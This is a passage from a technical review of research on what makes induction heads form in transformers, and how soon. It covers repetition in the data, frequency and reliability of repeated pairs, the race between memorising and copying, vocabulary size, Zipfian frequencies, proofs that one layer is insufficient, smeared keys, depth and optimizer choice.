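It helps because the model no longer has to learn everything at the same rate. The training signal along the direction of $\tilde x$ has strength $p+(1-p)/d$, compared with $(1-p)/d$ along every other direction. With $d=64$ and $p=0.1$, the first is about eight times the second. The model therefore soon learns the right output for $\tilde x$, which makes it useful to attend to the relevant position. As attention to that position rises, the other directions also get a larger signal, and the model learns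 them sooner too. The plateau length is proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt d}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

Without repetition ($p=0$), this is $T\sqrt d$. At $p=1$ it is $T$, because there is only one direction to learn. In between, the benefit depends strongly on the dimension. Using the same vector in a tenth of the samples shortens the plateau by 17% at $d=64$ but by a factor of 2.4 at $d=512$. At $d=64$, repetition in less than about 3% of samples doesn't help, since the fast direction is still too weak to make up for the signal taken from the other directions. In simulations, the plateau length grew as the 1.02 power of this expression, even when Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on data without the repeated vector.

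The benefit is temporary. The model still has to learn the remaining directions, and with $p=0.5$ it gets only half as much signal for them, so it falls behind a model trained without repetition. The toy model eventually reaches the same solution, but larger networks can overfit to the repeated items.

Transformers trained on the regression task also left the plateau sooner when one vector recurred across samples, especially in high dimensions, but no power law described the effect well. Learning after the drop slowed by different amounts, so Zucchet and colleagues marked the end of the plateau with a threshold closer to the initial loss. A lower loss threshold would have included more of that slowdown. When they queried two tokens more often than the rest in associative recall, the speed-up was about twofold, half of what repetition within the context achieved.

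### Repeated word pairs in web text

Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition in language-model training by cutting web text into 64-token chunks and controlling the share that contained at least one repeated word pair (the pattern A B ... A B). They selected existing chunks because adding or deleting words would have damaged the syntax. The chunk length was a compromise, because almost every 1,024-token chunk contains a repeated pair, while more than 95% of chunks of 16 tokens or fewer contain none. This lack of repetition may be why no induction heads formed at those short lengths.

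A higher share of chunks with repeated pairs made the heads grow faster once they had started to form. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the runs and lies between −1 and 1, was 0.93 between the share and the slope of this growth ($p=.002$). The share's correlation with the start of formation was −0.64 ($p=.12$). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects the slope but not the start.

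That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the two $p$-values come from only seven runs. With seven runs, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and an approximate 95% interval around −0.64 runs from −0.94 to 0.25. If the true correlation were −0.64, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three, and detecting it four times out of five would take around 17 runs. The observed correlation also has the sign the theory predicts, with more repetition going with an earlier start.

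The analysis also leaves out the run in which 30% of chunks had repeated pairs, because no heads formed within the billion training tokens. This is reasonable when comparing dates, but it removes the run where the delay could have been longest. If that run is counted as the latest of eight, and 30% was the lowest share, the correlation becomes −0.76 with a $p$-value of about .03. The negative result therefore depends on how one run is treated, though this doesn't establish a shift, because failing to form may be different from forming very late.

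Small shifts would also have been hard to measure. With a context length of 64 and a batch size of 16, induction heads began to form after about 21 million tokens of unfiltered text, and the snapshots at that point were 10 million tokens apart. If the chunk experiment used the same batch size, its snapshots could easily have been too far apart to show a change of 10% or 20% in formation time.

A large shift is less likely. If copying helps on only some share of sequences, the gradient that builds the circuit should shrink with that share, and under gradient flow halving the share would roughly double the time to formation. Differences that large would probably have put the seven runs in nearly perfect order. They may not have appeared because a previous-token head is useful in ordinary text even without repetition, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone.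 The first layer could then form at about the same time whatever the share of repeated pairs. In the small recall tasks, by contrast, the previous-token head has no use besides copying.

The criterion for formation matters here too. Zucchet and colleagues dated formation by thresholds, which make faster growth look like earlier formation, whereas Aoyama and colleagues dated it by the start of the rise. This difference can explain only part of the disagreement, because repetition also shortens the plateau in the toy model.

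### Frequency and reliability

A chunk with one repeated pair and a chunk with ten count the same in that experiment. Aoyama and colleagues therefore used two measures calculated token by token instead of the share of chunks. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those recurrences that are followed by the same token as before.

In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F has nothing after it, which counts as a failure. Two of the four recurrences therefore repeat the earlier continuation, and the reliability is 0.5. The product of the two measures, 0.2, is the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair.

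They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text, with 10,000 distinct tokens and a context length of 64. In each sequence, the first 32 tokens were all different, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained one model on each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies (0.01 to 0.9) and six reliabilities (0.1 to 0.9). They report only final scores, so these results don't show when induction heads formed.

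Heads formed when frequency and reliability were both high enough. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed at reliabilities of 0.3 and above but not at 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when nine tokens in ten were recurrences. Logit attribution, which measures copying, gave nearly the same dividing line. By that measure, though, the most repetitive data (0.9 on both) produced only a moderately strong head, weaker than those from some less repetitive data.

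Aoyama and colleagues fitted a smooth function to the final prefix-matching scores, in which the effect of reliability is about 2.6 times that of frequency on a logarithmic scale. Its boundary is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the required reliability is $0.156 \times 2.39$, or about 0.37. The boundary marks a predicted score of 0.5, so weaker heads can form slightly below it, as they did at a reliability of 0.3. At a reliability of 0.9, a frequency of 0.01 is enough. Since frequency can't exceed 1, no frequency is high enough to reach the boundary if reliability is below 0.156.

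Repetition is therefore far more useful when the same thing reliably follows the repeated item. In the small tasks, an item always has the same label within a context, so the step from item to label has a reliability of 1, and adding copies of an item creates more places where copying the earlier label gives the right answer. For most recurrences in web text, copying what followed the earlier occurrence gives the wrong prediction.

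### Why reliability matters more

Frequency determines how often an induction head can act, and reliability determines how much it gains each time. If the right continuation is the earlier one with probability $r$, and the model would otherwise give that token probability $b$, the best possible reduction in loss per recurrence is

$$r\ln\frac{r}{b} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-b}.$$

Doubling the frequency doubles the total gain, but doubling the reliability more than doubles it, because the head is right more often and can also predict with more confidence.

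The table applies this formula to four of the combinations, using rough guesses for $b$ of $0.03$ at a frequency of 0.9 and $0.01$ otherwise. The guess is higher at 0.9 because almost every next token is one of the thirty or so already in the context, so the model can give each of them a higher probability without an induction head.

| Frequency | Reliability | Tokens completing a repeated pair | Possible gain per token (nats) | Heads form? |
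|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.05 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.04 | No |

The number of repeated pairs predicts formation poorly, since 9% was not enough in one case and 3% was enough in another. Ranking the four cases by possible gain gives the right order, but gain isn't the whole explanation, because the fitted boundary also passes close to a frequency of 0.01 with a reliability of 0.9, where the gain is just under 0.04 nats. Reliable repetition may also help during training because successive examples push the weights in the same direction, whereas at a reliability of 0.1, nine recurrences in ten push against copying.

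The boundary does not hold for natural text. In 64-token chunks of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary requires a reliability of about 0.30, and the fitted function predicts a score close to zero. Yet their models formed induction heads on this text at this context length. Measuring only the second half of each chunk, to match the artificial data, raises both values slightly, but the reliability is still less than a third of what the boundary requires.

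Burstiness could explain the discrepancy. In the artificial text, every token had the same frequency and reliability. In natural text, commas and common words recur constantly with different continuations, while names and technical terms recur less often but with more reliable continuations. Suppose a tenth of the recurrences have a reliability of 0.7 and the rest have none. The average reliability is still 0.07, but the reliable tenth has a frequency of 0.017, which by itself lies almost on the boundary. An induction head could learn from those tokens and ignore the others, since its attention depends on the current token.

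Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much words differ in their tendency to repeat in pairs. A second grid could test whether this variation matters by keeping the average frequency and reliability fixed while concentrating the reliable repetitions in fewer and fewer tokens. Enough training snapshots would also show whether this concentration changes when the heads start to form or only how fast they grow.

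## What do the number of classes, the vocabulary and Zipfian frequencies change?

More distinct items in the training data affect induction heads in two opposite ways. If each item keeps its label throughout training, more items take longer to memorise, so the loss stays high for longer and copying can still reduce it. But the induction circuit must also distinguish more items and copy more labels, which can slow its formation.

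Chan and colleagues varied the number of classes in their character-classification experiments, training on 100, 1,600 or 12,800 classes while keeping 90% of training sequences bursty. Each increase improved accuracy on new characters and reduced accuracy on memorised labels. They reached 12,800 classes by rotating and flipping the original characters. Some characters look the same afterwards, so one image could have several labels, which also favours copying. The increase from 100 to 1,600 is therefore cleaner evidence for the effect of the number of classes.

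The network with 1,600 classes memorised much less even after the same number of exposures per class, so seeing each class less often can't fully explain the difference. It probably memorised less because it had already learned to copy, and so had little to gain from memorising. As with the burstiness results, we can't tell from these results whether extra classes make induction heads form earlier.

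### A race between memorising and copying

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) work out the timing of this competition in a one-layer network. Before training, they draw $K$ random item vectors of length 63 and give each a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each context contains $N=100$ of these items with their labels, and the query repeats one of the items. An item and its label share a token, so the network needs no previous-token head to connect them and has to learn only the second half of the induction circuit, matching and copying. The attention layer feeds into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers without attention that can memorise labels.

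Their theory assumes that memorising and copying happen in separate sub-circuits, whose outputs add up. The MLP sees only the query item. Two numbers describe the attention head: the strength of matching, $m$, and the strength $g$ with which the head passes the retrieved label to the output. Let $c$ be the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the $K$ items. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorises. While $g$ is small,

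$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{c\,e^m}{N}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{c\,g\,e^m}{N}.$$

Matching and copying speed each other up, as in the other minimal models. Memorising slows the head's learning through the factor $c$. If the MLP has already memorised an item's label, that item adds almost nothing to the loss and so gives the head almost no gradient. Before the head forms, it barely affects memorising, because it changes the loss only by an amount of order $1/N$.

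If both strengths start at zero, the two equations give $m \approx g^2/2$. Substituting this into the first equation and integrating shows that the head forms at the time $t$ when

$$2\int_0^t c(s)\,ds \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N \approx 2.5N.$$

If the MLP never memorises, $c$ stays at 1/2 and the left side equals $t$. The head then forms at $t \approx 2.5N$, or 251 for 100 pairs, where time is proportional to the number of updates. Memorisation makes the left side grow more and more slowly, and if it levels off below 251, the head never forms.

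Let $M_K$ be the value at which the left side levels off with $K$ classes. The theory doesn't predict $M_K$, so Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP alone on datasets of different sizes and measured it. They found that $M_K$ grows as $K^{0.7}$, so ten times as many classes take about five times as long to memorise.

In the full network with 100 pairs per context, the switch from memorising to copying came at about 10,000 classes, so $M_K$ must be about 251 at that point. The scaling law gives $M_K$ for other numbers of classes. The table's formation times are calculated from these values on the assumption that $c$ falls exponentially. Under that assumption, memorising multiplies the formation time by $-r\ln(1-1/r)$, where $r = (K/10{,}000)^{0.7}$.

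| Classes | $M_K$ | Formation time, compared with no memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | Never forms |
| 5,000 | 154 | Never forms |
| 12,000 | 285 | 2.4 times as long |
| 20,000 | 407 | 1.6 times as long |
| 100,000 | 1,260 | 1.1 times as long |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 1.02 times as long |

Nguyen and Reddy did not calculate these delays, and a different curve for $c$ would change them, but the general pattern follows from their equations. Below the threshold number of classes, the head doesn't form, and adding classes only helps if it brings the number past the threshold. Just above the threshold, adding classes makes the head form much earlier. Far above it, adding classes makes almost no difference, because the MLP has memorised so little by the time the head forms.

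### Is it speed or capacity?

At the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy's network learns to copy first, even though it has the capacity to memorise all the labels. Its MLP, trained alone, could memorise 10,000 labels almost perfectly. They therefore reject, for their network, the simpler explanation that it has to copy because the MLP can't store the labels of so many classes.

Context length provides a better test. A longer context slows the head in proportion to $N$ but doesn't affect the MLP, which receives only the query. The threshold should therefore rise as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy measured it in the full network at several context lengths and found an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the context raises the threshold about 2.7 times. This is strong evidence for the race, because the 0.7 came from separate experiments with no attention layer. If the MLP's capacity set the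 threshold, it would be unclear why the threshold depends on context length.

The arrangement of labels can also stop the head from forming. When Nguyen and Reddy drew labels at random, one label was usually a little more common than the other in each context, and the query was slightly more likely to have the more common one. This initially moves $g$ in the right direction. When they removed that advantage by training networks on contexts with exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold rose greatly, and many networks never learned to copy. Reddy's earlier network failed for much the same reason when every context contained every label.

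Gibson and colleagues tested the race in a two-layer transformer, which must also learn a previous-token head. They trained it on a fixed set of $K$ Markov chains with ten symbols each. The network could either memorise the chains, identify the one it was seeing and recall its transition probabilities, or form a statistical induction head that counts transitions in the context. The induction head formed only when $K$ was more than about 94. Above that number, the formation time did not depend on $K$, as expected from the race when $K$ is well above the threshold.

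They then changed the speed of each competitor directly. Reducing the gradient on previous-token attention, without changing the architecture or the training data, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second layer's MLP the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence made memorising much easier and raised the threshold about tenfold. A capacity limit can't easily explain the first result, since slowing the head doesn't give the network more room to memorise. Both interventions used only four random seeds, and Reddy is an author of both papers, so an independent replication would be useful.

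There seems to be a second, much higher threshold at roughly 7,000 chains, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to a limit on how many chains the network can represent. Between 94 chains and this threshold, the network first formed an induction head but later replaced it by memorising the chains. Gibson and colleagues found that the time this took with $K$ chains grew as $(7000-K)^{-2}$. Under this law, the head lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and indefinitely above 7,000. The threshold is an extrapolation, because a network that hasn't yet memorised its chains might still do so with more training.

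In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorisation continues after the induction head forms, but the head slows it by a factor of $e^{-g}$. If weight decay keeps pulling $g$ down, the head fades once the MLP has memorised enough to replace it. A network that formed an induction head early on can then have none when it is tested at the end of a long run.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same pattern differently, by treating a network's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. The weights depend on how well each strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. Memorising becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, so the network needs more training before the better fit of memorising outweighs its complexity. With only three fitted parameters, their model closely reproduces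 transformer predictions across three tasks. It also predicts that the time until memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which agrees with the law Gibson and colleagues found.

The two accounts may describe the same process, since a network probably takes longer to learn a more complex solution. But they imply different ways to move the threshold. Reducing the gradient on previous-token attention doubled the threshold, even though it changes neither the complexity of the finished strategies nor how well they predict the data. Learning speeds therefore seem more useful for predicting when the head forms.

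### More items to match and more labels to copy

In the two-pair task of Singh and colleagues, labels change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. More classes therefore can't help induction heads form by slowing memorisation, and any effect on timing comes from the induction circuit itself. Singh and colleagues raised the number of classes and the number of labels separately, and either change delayed the drop in the loss, mostly by lengthening the plateau.

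They used clamping to find out why. When they supplied the first layer and copying from the start, so that the network only had to learn matching, more classes slowed learning but more labels didn't. When they supplied everything except copying, more labels slowed learning but more classes didn't. When they supplied only the first layer, both changes slowed learning of the rest of the circuit, so this test could not separate the two causes.

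Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes require more precise matching and more labels require more precise copying. This seems to conflict with the race results, where formation time stops depending on $K$ once $K$ is large. The Markov chain results don't conflict, because Gibson and colleagues varied the number of chains but always used ten symbols, so adding chains never gave the head more symbols to tell apart.

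Nguyen and Reddy increased the number of items, but their items were vectors with only 63 dimensions. A few hundred random vectors cover every direction in such a space, and a head that can compare vectors in every direction can match any new item. The standard setting of Singh and colleagues has only 50 classes, so each extra class probably adds a direction that the network has not yet learned to compare. If this explanation is right, the delay from extra classes should level off once the classes greatly outnumber the dimensions in which the items vary. Measuring how long induction heads take to form with several hundred or a few thousand classes, always with new labels in each sequence, would test this.

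### Vocabulary size

For tokens, the delay may not level off in the same way. In the associative recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, each token in the vocabulary adds its own input dimension. Tokens serve as both keys and values, so a larger vocabulary also gives the network more keys to match and more values to copy. In their fitted law, the number of updates before the model learns to recall grows as $V^{0.79}$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of updates by about 1.7, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 6.

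Zucchet and colleagues regard an exponent of 0.79 as fairly low. The wait grew as the 1.29 power of the dimension when they trained transformers on their regression task. They suggest that the recall model has less to learn because the residual stream already carries most of the information about a token from one layer to the next. A model trained on the regression task has to learn an arbitrary linear map.

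Their toy model suggests another interpretation of the exponent. Attention and the output matrix speed up each other's growth, so their joint growth rate is the square root of the product of their separate rates. Increasing the dimension $d$ slows only the output matrix, in proportion to $d$, so the wait grows as $\sqrt d$. If it slowed both by that factor, the wait would grow as $d$.

In associative recall, a given token is the queried key in only about one in $V$ sequences, and it is the correct value equally rarely. A larger vocabulary should therefore slow the learning of both matching and copying, but not necessarily of previous-token attention, which can work by position alone. An exponent between 0.5 and 1 would be reasonable if the vocabulary slows some parts of the circuit and not others.

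This argument supports only limited conclusions, because the network and optimizer can change the exponents a great deal. For the regression task, the dimension exponent was 0.49 in simulations of the toy model but 1.29 in the transformer. Zucchet and colleagues also used smaller learning rates for large vocabularies, which probably explains some of the 0.79.

Singh and colleagues caution that a larger vocabulary may make copying harder and delay induction heads in language models. Developers often prefer large vocabularies because they encode the same text in fewer tokens, so more of it fits into the context. The tokenizer also affects how much repetition the training data contains. Aoyama and colleagues point out that splitting words into fragments increases the number of repeated token pairs, because a rare name made of two fragments produces the same pair every time it recurs. A larger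 vocabulary leaves more words whole, which removes some of the most reliable repetition.

Both effects suggest later formation, but it would take experiments with language models to show how much later. Aoyama and colleagues based their batch-context law on GPT-2 runs that all used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and they expect a different vocabulary size to change when induction heads form. The law's constant may therefore be too low for models with much larger vocabularies.

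### Zipfian frequencies

The experiments so far either used equally common items or did not vary how common the items were. In natural language, a few words are very frequent and most are rare. A network can memorise what usually goes with a frequent item because the item appears in many training examples. A rare item may appear only a few times, so copying from the context is often the only way to predict correctly what goes with it.

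Chan and colleagues varied the Zipf exponent $a$ of their character classes. When all classes were equally common ($a=0$), the network learned to use the context but did not memorise. As $a$ increased, it got better at recalling the labels of the ten most common classes and worse at using the context. Near $a=1$ it did both well. For every exponent, accuracy on rare classes stayed at chance when the context gave no help.

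The best exponent might be near 1 because memorising the most common classes is then useful, but most items still come from other classes. With 1,600 classes, the ten most common make up 0.6% of items at $a=0$, 37% at $a=1$ and 94% at $a=2$. Memorising ten labels therefore helps very little at $a=0$ but solves almost the whole task at $a=2$. Chan and colleagues note that an exponent of about 1 also fits many natural languages, but they describe the match as a coincidence and the best value as specific to their training set-up.

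Nguyen and Reddy also consider the limit of very many classes. When the exponent is 1 or less, rare items that the MLP hasn't memorised continue to dominate the loss, so $M_K$ has no upper limit and the head always forms eventually. When the exponent is greater than 1, a fixed number of common classes can account for most of the data, however many rare classes there are.

These results concern whether a network learns to copy, but the effect of skew on timing is less clear. Chan and colleagues averaged accuracy over training steps 400,000 to 500,000, long after an induction head would normally have formed. Nguyen and Reddy gave all items the same frequency in their timing experiments.

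Their equations allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the MLP memorises the ten most common of 1,600 classes immediately and none of the others. The factor $c$ then falls in proportion to the share of items that come from the other classes. The head would take about 1.6 times as long to form as it would without any memorising if the skew is moderate ($a=1$), and about 17 times as long if it is strong ($a=2$).

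Skew could also make induction heads form earlier. If the experimenter draws 100 items independently from 1,600 classes with $a=1$, the most common class appears about 13 times in each context, and this repetition shortens the plateau. The network also gets more practice at matching and copying the few most frequent tokens. Zucchet and colleagues got a twofold speed-up by querying two tokens more often, in a task that memorising can't solve and so can't delay. When a network can both memorise and copy, the net effect of skew could be to make formation earlier or later.

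### Nine artificial languages

Aoyama and colleagues tested the shape of the frequency distribution in artificial languages with 10,000 tokens. Each language is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities they chose to make token frequencies Zipfian, bell-shaped (Gaussian) or uniform. They also varied whether the next token depends on the current one and whether tokens fall into categories. Two tokens belong to the same category if similar tokens tend to follow them, as with nouns or verbs. If the next token doesn't depend on the current one, every token has the same continuations, so there can be no separate categories. This leaves three combinations for each frequency distribution, or nine languages in total.

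They again controlled frequency and reliability, and again report only final scores. The table gives the results at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3, which is close to the formation boundary, and at 0.9 for both. It also gives the next token's entropy, or how unpredictable that token is when the current one is known, before the experimenters impose any repetition.

| Token frequencies | Next token depends on current one? | Categories? | Entropy (bits) | Heads at 0.1 and 0.3? | Heads at 0.9 and 0.9? |
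|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian | Yes | Yes | 6.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Zipfian | Yes | No | 6.2 | No | Yes |
| Zipfian | No | No | 9.5 | No | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | 6.2 | No | Yes |
| Gaussian | Yes | No | 6.2 | No | Yes |
| Gaussian | No | No | 12.3 | No | No |
| Uniform | Yes | Yes | 6.5 | No | Yes |
| Uniform | Yes | No | 6.5 | No | Yes |
| Uniform | No | No | 13.3 | No | No |

With a frequency and reliability of 0.1, no language produced induction heads. With both at 0.9, all six languages with dependence between neighbouring tokens produced them, whatever the frequency distribution. The distribution mattered only near the boundary, where the Zipfian language with both dependence and categories was the only one to produce heads. The Zipfian language without categories produced none there, so Zipfian frequencies alone were not enough.

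The Zipfian and Gaussian languages with dependence and categories have almost the same entropy, so predictability probably doesn't explain why only one of them produced heads. A lack of clear categories doesn't seem to explain why the uniform language produced no heads either. Its tokens had an average similarity of 0.37 within categories and 0.001 between them, a larger gap than the 0.40 and 0.10 in the Zipfian language.

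The earlier experiment with word-pair statistics from web text is consistent with this. Those statistics are roughly Zipfian, include dependence and categories, and also produced heads at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3. But the claim that frequency distribution matters near the boundary is based on one successful language at one setting. Testing a few more reliabilities between 0.2 and 0.5 would show whether Zipfian frequencies and categories move the boundary.

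The effect of dependence is much clearer, because no language without it produced induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score, even with a great deal of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the current token gives no information about the next. But the languages without dependence are also much less predictable, and this experiment can't separate the effect of predictability from that of dependence.

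Only the final scores are known, so some of the five languages that had dependence but produced no heads near the boundary may just have been slow to form them. If they would have formed heads after two billion tokens instead of one, the Zipfian language's advantage would be that it formed them earlier. Longer runs with regular snapshots could settle this, and would also directly measure how Zipfian frequencies affect the formation time.

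## How do layer count, architecture and optimizer affect timing?

All the models Olsson and colleagues trained with two or more layers formed induction heads, but none of the one-layer models did. In the small models, the loss curves of deeper networks stay close to the one-layer curve until the heads form, then separate from it.

### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer can't identify the token that came after A, because an attention score depends only on the two positions it compares. Some other one-layer solution may be possible, perhaps one that uses many heads, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that any such solution needs a model whose size grows with the length of the input.

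The proof treats the model as a way to send a message. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her $i$th bit. Since she doesn't know $i$, her message needs at least $k$ bits.

The same problem can be written as a sequence of the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a ? before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and a ? at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The first ? is followed by a 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

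In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. Before normalisation, the weight on a position depends only on what is there and on the final ?. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her own positions without knowing Bob's number, and Bob can add the rest. For each head, she sends him one averaged vector and the logarithm of its total weight. With $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits per number, the message takes at most $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must contain at least $k$ bits, and the sequence has $n=2k+1$ tokens, so

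$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

A one-layer model therefore has to grow at least in proportion to its context length. Extra processing before or after the attention layer doesn't help, because the proof holds for any function there.

This argument fails for two layers because the first layer can copy each of Bob's symbols into the position after it. The second layer's weight on Alice's bit then depends on Bob's symbol as well, so Alice can't compute her part of the sum alone. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length and a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. Doubling the context doubles the lower bound for one layer, but for two layers it adds only a fixed number of bits to each number.

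The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with context length, and it is less restrictive at the sizes people train. The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues have 12 heads that each output 64 numbers, or about 12,000 bits in total at 16 bits per number. A context of 8,192 tokens built as in the proof contains only about 4,100 of Alice's bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer solution. With their vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, however, each of Alice's entries could hold 16 bits instead of one, for a total of about 65,000 bits, which is probably too many for one layer.

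In practice, one-layer models seem to fail well before they reach this limit. Sanford and colleagues note that Bietti and colleagues struggled to train one-layer transformers on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn. A model that compresses the whole context into a few vectors may exist, but gradient descent may not find it easily.

### Two layers are enough for longer patterns

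Ekbote and colleagues (2025) prove in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that two layers with one head each are enough for a Markov chain of any order $k$. In such a chain, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, so the network has to find every earlier place where the same $k$ symbols occurred and count what followed. Earlier constructions used either two layers with about $k$ heads or three layers with one head each.

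A simpler version of their construction has two heads in the first layer. At each position, the first head blends the last $k$ symbols into one vector, giving each symbol three times the weight of the one after it. For $k=2$, the blend is $(3A+B)/4$ after A B and $(A+3B)/4$ after B A, so it records the order as well as the symbols. The second head blends the $k$ symbols *before* the current one in the same way. The second layer compares the first head's blend at the last position with the second head's blend at every earlier position. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the two histories match, but 0.6 for A B against B A. Scaling up these scores concentrates attention on exact matches.

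The number of parameters doesn't grow with $k$, but their precision must. Longer patterns therefore need no extra depth, though training may still take longer. Ekbote and colleagues' proof that gradient descent learns the induction head covers only $k=1$ in a simplified model. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains with $k=2$, the networks went through several plateaus before finding the solution.

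### Smeared keys

If formation waits for two layers to start working together, a model that doesn't need the first of them should form induction heads sooner. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how attention heads compute their keys. In what they call the smeared-key architecture, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

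Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. (The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its ordinary key.) At a weight of 1, the head works as usual. At lower weights, the key of B in the sequence A B also contains the key of A, so a later A can attend to B without a previous-token head. Suppose the query from A scores 10 against the key of A and 0 against everything else. With a mixing weight of 0.2, the earlier B scores 8 and the earlier A scores 2, so B gets about 400 times as much attention.

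One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. In two-layer models, smeared keys made induction heads form earlier, and the jump in in-context learning shifted with them. Olsson and colleagues say the effect holds for "two-layer and larger models", but they present smeared-key results only for one and two layers.

Removing the need for a previous-token head made induction heads form earlier, which is the strongest causal evidence that assembling the circuit sets the formation time in language models. Changing the batch size, context length or text also changes many other things about training. In this comparison, the models trained on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size, context length and learning-rate schedule, so none of these can explain the earlier formation. If formation depended on reaching a point in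 the schedule, or on the model first learning common word pairs, the change should not have affected when the heads formed. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments support the same conclusion in more detail, but only on a small matching task.

The evidence has weaknesses. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, so they can't compare the shift with the variation between seeds. They also don't state the size of the shift, because they designed the experiment to show that induction heads cause in-context learning, not to measure timing. Smearing also lets every head use pairs of adjacent tokens, which could help the model in ways unrelated to induction.

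In theory, induction heads could form much sooner if the first layer already works when training starts. In the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues, the loss drops at a time of about $2.5N^2$ for $N$ item-label pairs. If the first layer works perfectly from the start, this falls to about $1.5N$, because only one layer still has to find its target among many tokens. With 100 pairs, the drop comes at 150 instead of 25,000. The speedup should be much smaller in language models, because they train on predictions at every position and have other uses for a previous-token head.

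Token counts also understate the gain because the learning rate warms up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the warm-up was linear, a model that forms its heads in half as many tokens during that period needs only a quarter of the total learning rate, summed over updates.

### More than two layers

Induction heads form in transformers with two layers but not in those with one, and there is much less evidence that further layers change when they form. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have one to six layers, all with the same width and the same number of heads per layer. Those with at least two layers all formed induction heads within the same window, between roughly 1 and 3 billion training tokens. This is the closest their data comes to isolating the effect of depth, but each extra layer also adds parameters. In the models with MLPs, going from two layers to six triples the parameter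 count outside the embeddings, from about 14 million to 42 million.

The attention-only versions of these models allow one comparison at equal size. A six-layer attention-only model has about 14 million parameters, the same as a two-layer model with MLPs (calculated from the layer width). Both formed induction heads within the same window, so tripling the depth did not change the timing dramatically. However, only one of the models has MLPs, and the window is wide enough to hide a twofold difference in timing.

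The full-scale models are even less useful for isolating depth, because their width grows in proportion to their depth. From 4 to 40 layers, the parameter count rises a thousandfold. Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of parameter count in language models, but their larger models are also deeper, so their results don't isolate depth either.

Deeper models don't seem to use their extra layers to build a longer circuit. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the models with MLPs and five or six layers, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer, and in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the network. A deep model has many more pairs of heads that could become an induction circuit, so one pair might form it earlier by chance. If so, the effect on timing is too small to see in these experiments.

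Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of layers and the number of heads separately, on their regression task with one relevant vector. They fitted

$$U_{\text{plateau}} = 1.03\,d^{1.27}\,T^{0.70}\,L^{0.06}\,H^{0.16},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, $T$ the context length, $L$ the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads. Doubling the layers lengthens the plateau by 4%, and doubling the heads lengthens it by 12%. Both changes add parameters, so on this task neither depth nor parameter count has much effect. But the task needs only one attention layer, and they didn't retune the learning rate for each size, which could account for effects this small.

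None of these experiments varies depth at a fixed parameter count and measures when induction heads form. Such an experiment could make deeper models narrower and tune the learning rate for each model. It would also need several seeds per setting, since the effect is probably small.

### Optimizer and learning rate

Zucchet and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the optimizer. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on the regression task with either Adam or SGD, hand-tuning the learning rate for each. SGD took up to almost 100 times as long on the hardest settings. The table gives their fitted plateau lengths in updates, including those for task variants relevant to positional encoding.

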